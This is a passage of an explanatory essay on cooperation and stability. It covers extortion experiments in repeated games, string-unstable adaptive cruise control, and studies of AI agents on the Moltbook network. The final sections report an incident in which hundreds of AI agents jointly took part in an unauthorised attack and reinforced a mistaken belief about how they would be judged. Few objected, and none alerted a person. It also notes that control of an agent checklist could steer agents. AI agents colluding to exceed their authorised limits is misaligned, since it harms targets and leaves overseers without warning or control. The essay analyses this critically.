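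More rounds give people time to learn how a partly random partner responds to them. But length alone did not make students yield, since their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds when they did not know their opponent was a program. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Students who know they face a fixed program also have no reason to hope that refusing to cooperate will change its behaviour. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

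Extortion was still worse for the pair. In the long game with a known program, students earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program, as inferred from the relation each program enforces between the two players' scores. The pairs' totals were therefore about 4.6 and 5.0.

### Incentives to keep extorting

Neither experiment could show whether refusal makes an extortioner give up, because the programs could not adapt. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports 49-round games between people, some of whom could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players and came out ahead only with the bonus. Their partners often gave up some of their own earnings to retaliate, but the extortioners did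 not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. This fits the theory, in which refusal does not deter a player who cares mainly about staying ahead.

Power over the partner can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1. When the player with this power did not extort, both players averaged 22.1 cents. The players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

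Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the game's payoffs. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

### Stable cars in an unstable line

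Deployed machines show the difference between a unit and a group more clearly, though in a setting without manipulation. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen time gap behind the car ahead. Engineers call it plant stable if the car settles back into steady following when nothing disturbs it. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance, such as brief braking by the leader, shrinks as it travels back through the line. If the disturbance grows instead, it can create a traffic jam with no visible cause.

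Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe an ACC car with this equation, in which the car's sensors add a short delay:

acceleration = *k*₁(gap − *η* − *t* × own speed) + *k*₂(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here *η* is the gap the car keeps at a standstill, *t* is the desired time gap, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how strongly the car reacts to gap errors and speed differences, respectively. Without the delay, any car with positive *k*₁ and *k*₂ settles at its desired gap once the car ahead holds a steady speed.

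String stability is harder to achieve. A follower that reacts weakly to braking lets the gap become too short, so it must drive more slowly than the car ahead to restore it. The next car therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed. Again ignoring the delay, a follower avoids amplifying regular swings in the speed of the car ahead, at every frequency, only if *k*₁*t*² + 2*k*₂*t* is at least 2. One of the tested cars, at its closest following setting, had *k*₁ = 0.052, *k*₂ = 0.338 and *t* = 0.82, so the sum was only about 0.59.

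Gunter and colleagues estimated these values for seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers by driving each behind a single lead car. All seven were string unstable at both their closest and their widest following settings. To check this on the road, they put seven identical cars behind a leader travelling at 50 mph. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. That car fell below the system's minimum operating speed, so its driver had to take over. The disturbance grew by about 23% per car on average.

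The researchers tested only one model in a long line of cars, so the result for the other six depends on the fitted equation. They also did not compare ACC with human drivers, and cautioned that ACC might still do better. Later test-track data in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) suggest that it does worse. Commercial ACC systems were again string unstable, while 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were in the stable range.

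These tests concern disturbances, not manipulation, and a car that amplifies braking may be easy or hard to fool. They show only that a group can be unstable even when each unit is stable. The problem is not inherent in automation, since Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which cars that exchanged data with each other achieved string stability.

### AI agents on an open network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave researchers a chance to observe large numbers of agents with different owners. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days. They found little sustained interaction:

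- 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started.
- Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.
- 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts were disagreements.

Low disagreement on this scale is not evidence of consensus. The lack of mutual influence is also not evidence of robustness, because an agent that never reads a reply has had no chance to resist the argument in it.

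The agents did respond to the platform. Most ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work continuously on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the platform's instructions. New limits on posting had immediate effects, while general advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Whoever controlled the checklist might therefore be able to influence agents that barely reacted to one another.

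In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more social behavior in the activity of 148,000 agents. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards and that they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent can copy a community's style without holding a conversation there.

Agents seem to have collaborated rarely and poorly. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched 60,045 technical discussions for cases in which at least three agents worked together for at least half an hour. They found 164, of which 6.7% reached their threshold for success. On average, these discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length and subject.

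This comparison does not show that working together made the results worse. Yee and Koh acknowledge that agents may have collaborated on harder problems, and that the data do not record which model each agent used. Their scoring also favours code, because a discussion that solved a problem without producing code could earn at most 0.3 for the quality of its comments, below the 0.5 required for success.

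Human involvement makes the Moltbook evidence even harder to interpret. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, people were often directing the bots behind the scenes. Either a manipulative post or a refusal may therefore reflect the bot owner's instructions.

### When working together is the harm

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack in July 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents' cooperation was itself the harm, so more cooperation is not always better.

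*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) argues that a group's ability to coordinate, the accuracy of its beliefs and its respect for its authorised limits do not always occur together. In this incident, many agents coordinated around a mistaken belief about how their work would be judged, which they confirmed to each other without adding any evidence.

A few agents refused to take part or challenged the others. Simon notes that this seldom changed the group's course, and that a handful of agents considered alerting a person but none did. An agent that quietly withdraws keeps its own conduct sound, but the others can continue without it.

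The share of agents that joined the attack does not measure how easily an agent gives in to its peers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigation covered only those that had already found a way to communicate. It had no control group of similar agents working without contact, and it did not measure how well each agent resisted pressure before it met the others. Agents that joined might have been easily persuaded, or might already have been looking for a way to break the rules.

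The Moltbook studies have the same two gaps. The platform changed its instructions for everyone, so no comparable group kept the old ones, and nobody had tested the agents individually before they joined. To separate the effect of individual resistance from that of contact, researchers would need to test agents alone and then randomly assign them to isolated or connected groups. Gunter and colleagues could compare a single car with a group more directly, because they had measured how one car followed its leader before they put seven in a line.
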